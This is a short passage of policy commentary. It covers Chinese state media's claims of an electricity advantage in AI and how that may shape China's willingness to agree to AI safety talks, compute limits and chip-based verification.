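Chinese state media are confident about China's power advantage. Global Times acknowledges that America leads in advanced chips and frontier models, but compares its electricity supply to the shortest stave of a barrel, which determines how much the barrel can hold. It expects cheaper power to extend China's reach in the meantime. Beijing Review asks which country's energy strategy will prove more effective, and contrasts China's central planning with America's trouble over data centres. Both articles are aimed at foreign readers, so they show how the government wants China to look more than what it would accept in private. But anyone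 in Beijing who believes them has a reason to wait, because China could bargain from a stronger position once it had the chips to use its electricity.

China is therefore probably more willing to talk about accidents, and perhaps about the most dangerous abilities, than to accept inspections or limits on its computing. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China more cooperative, but Ding expects the chip controls that protect the lead to make it less cooperative. He is particularly worried about agreements that rely on checks built into the chips. China would have to trust those checks, and it is trying to stop using American chips.
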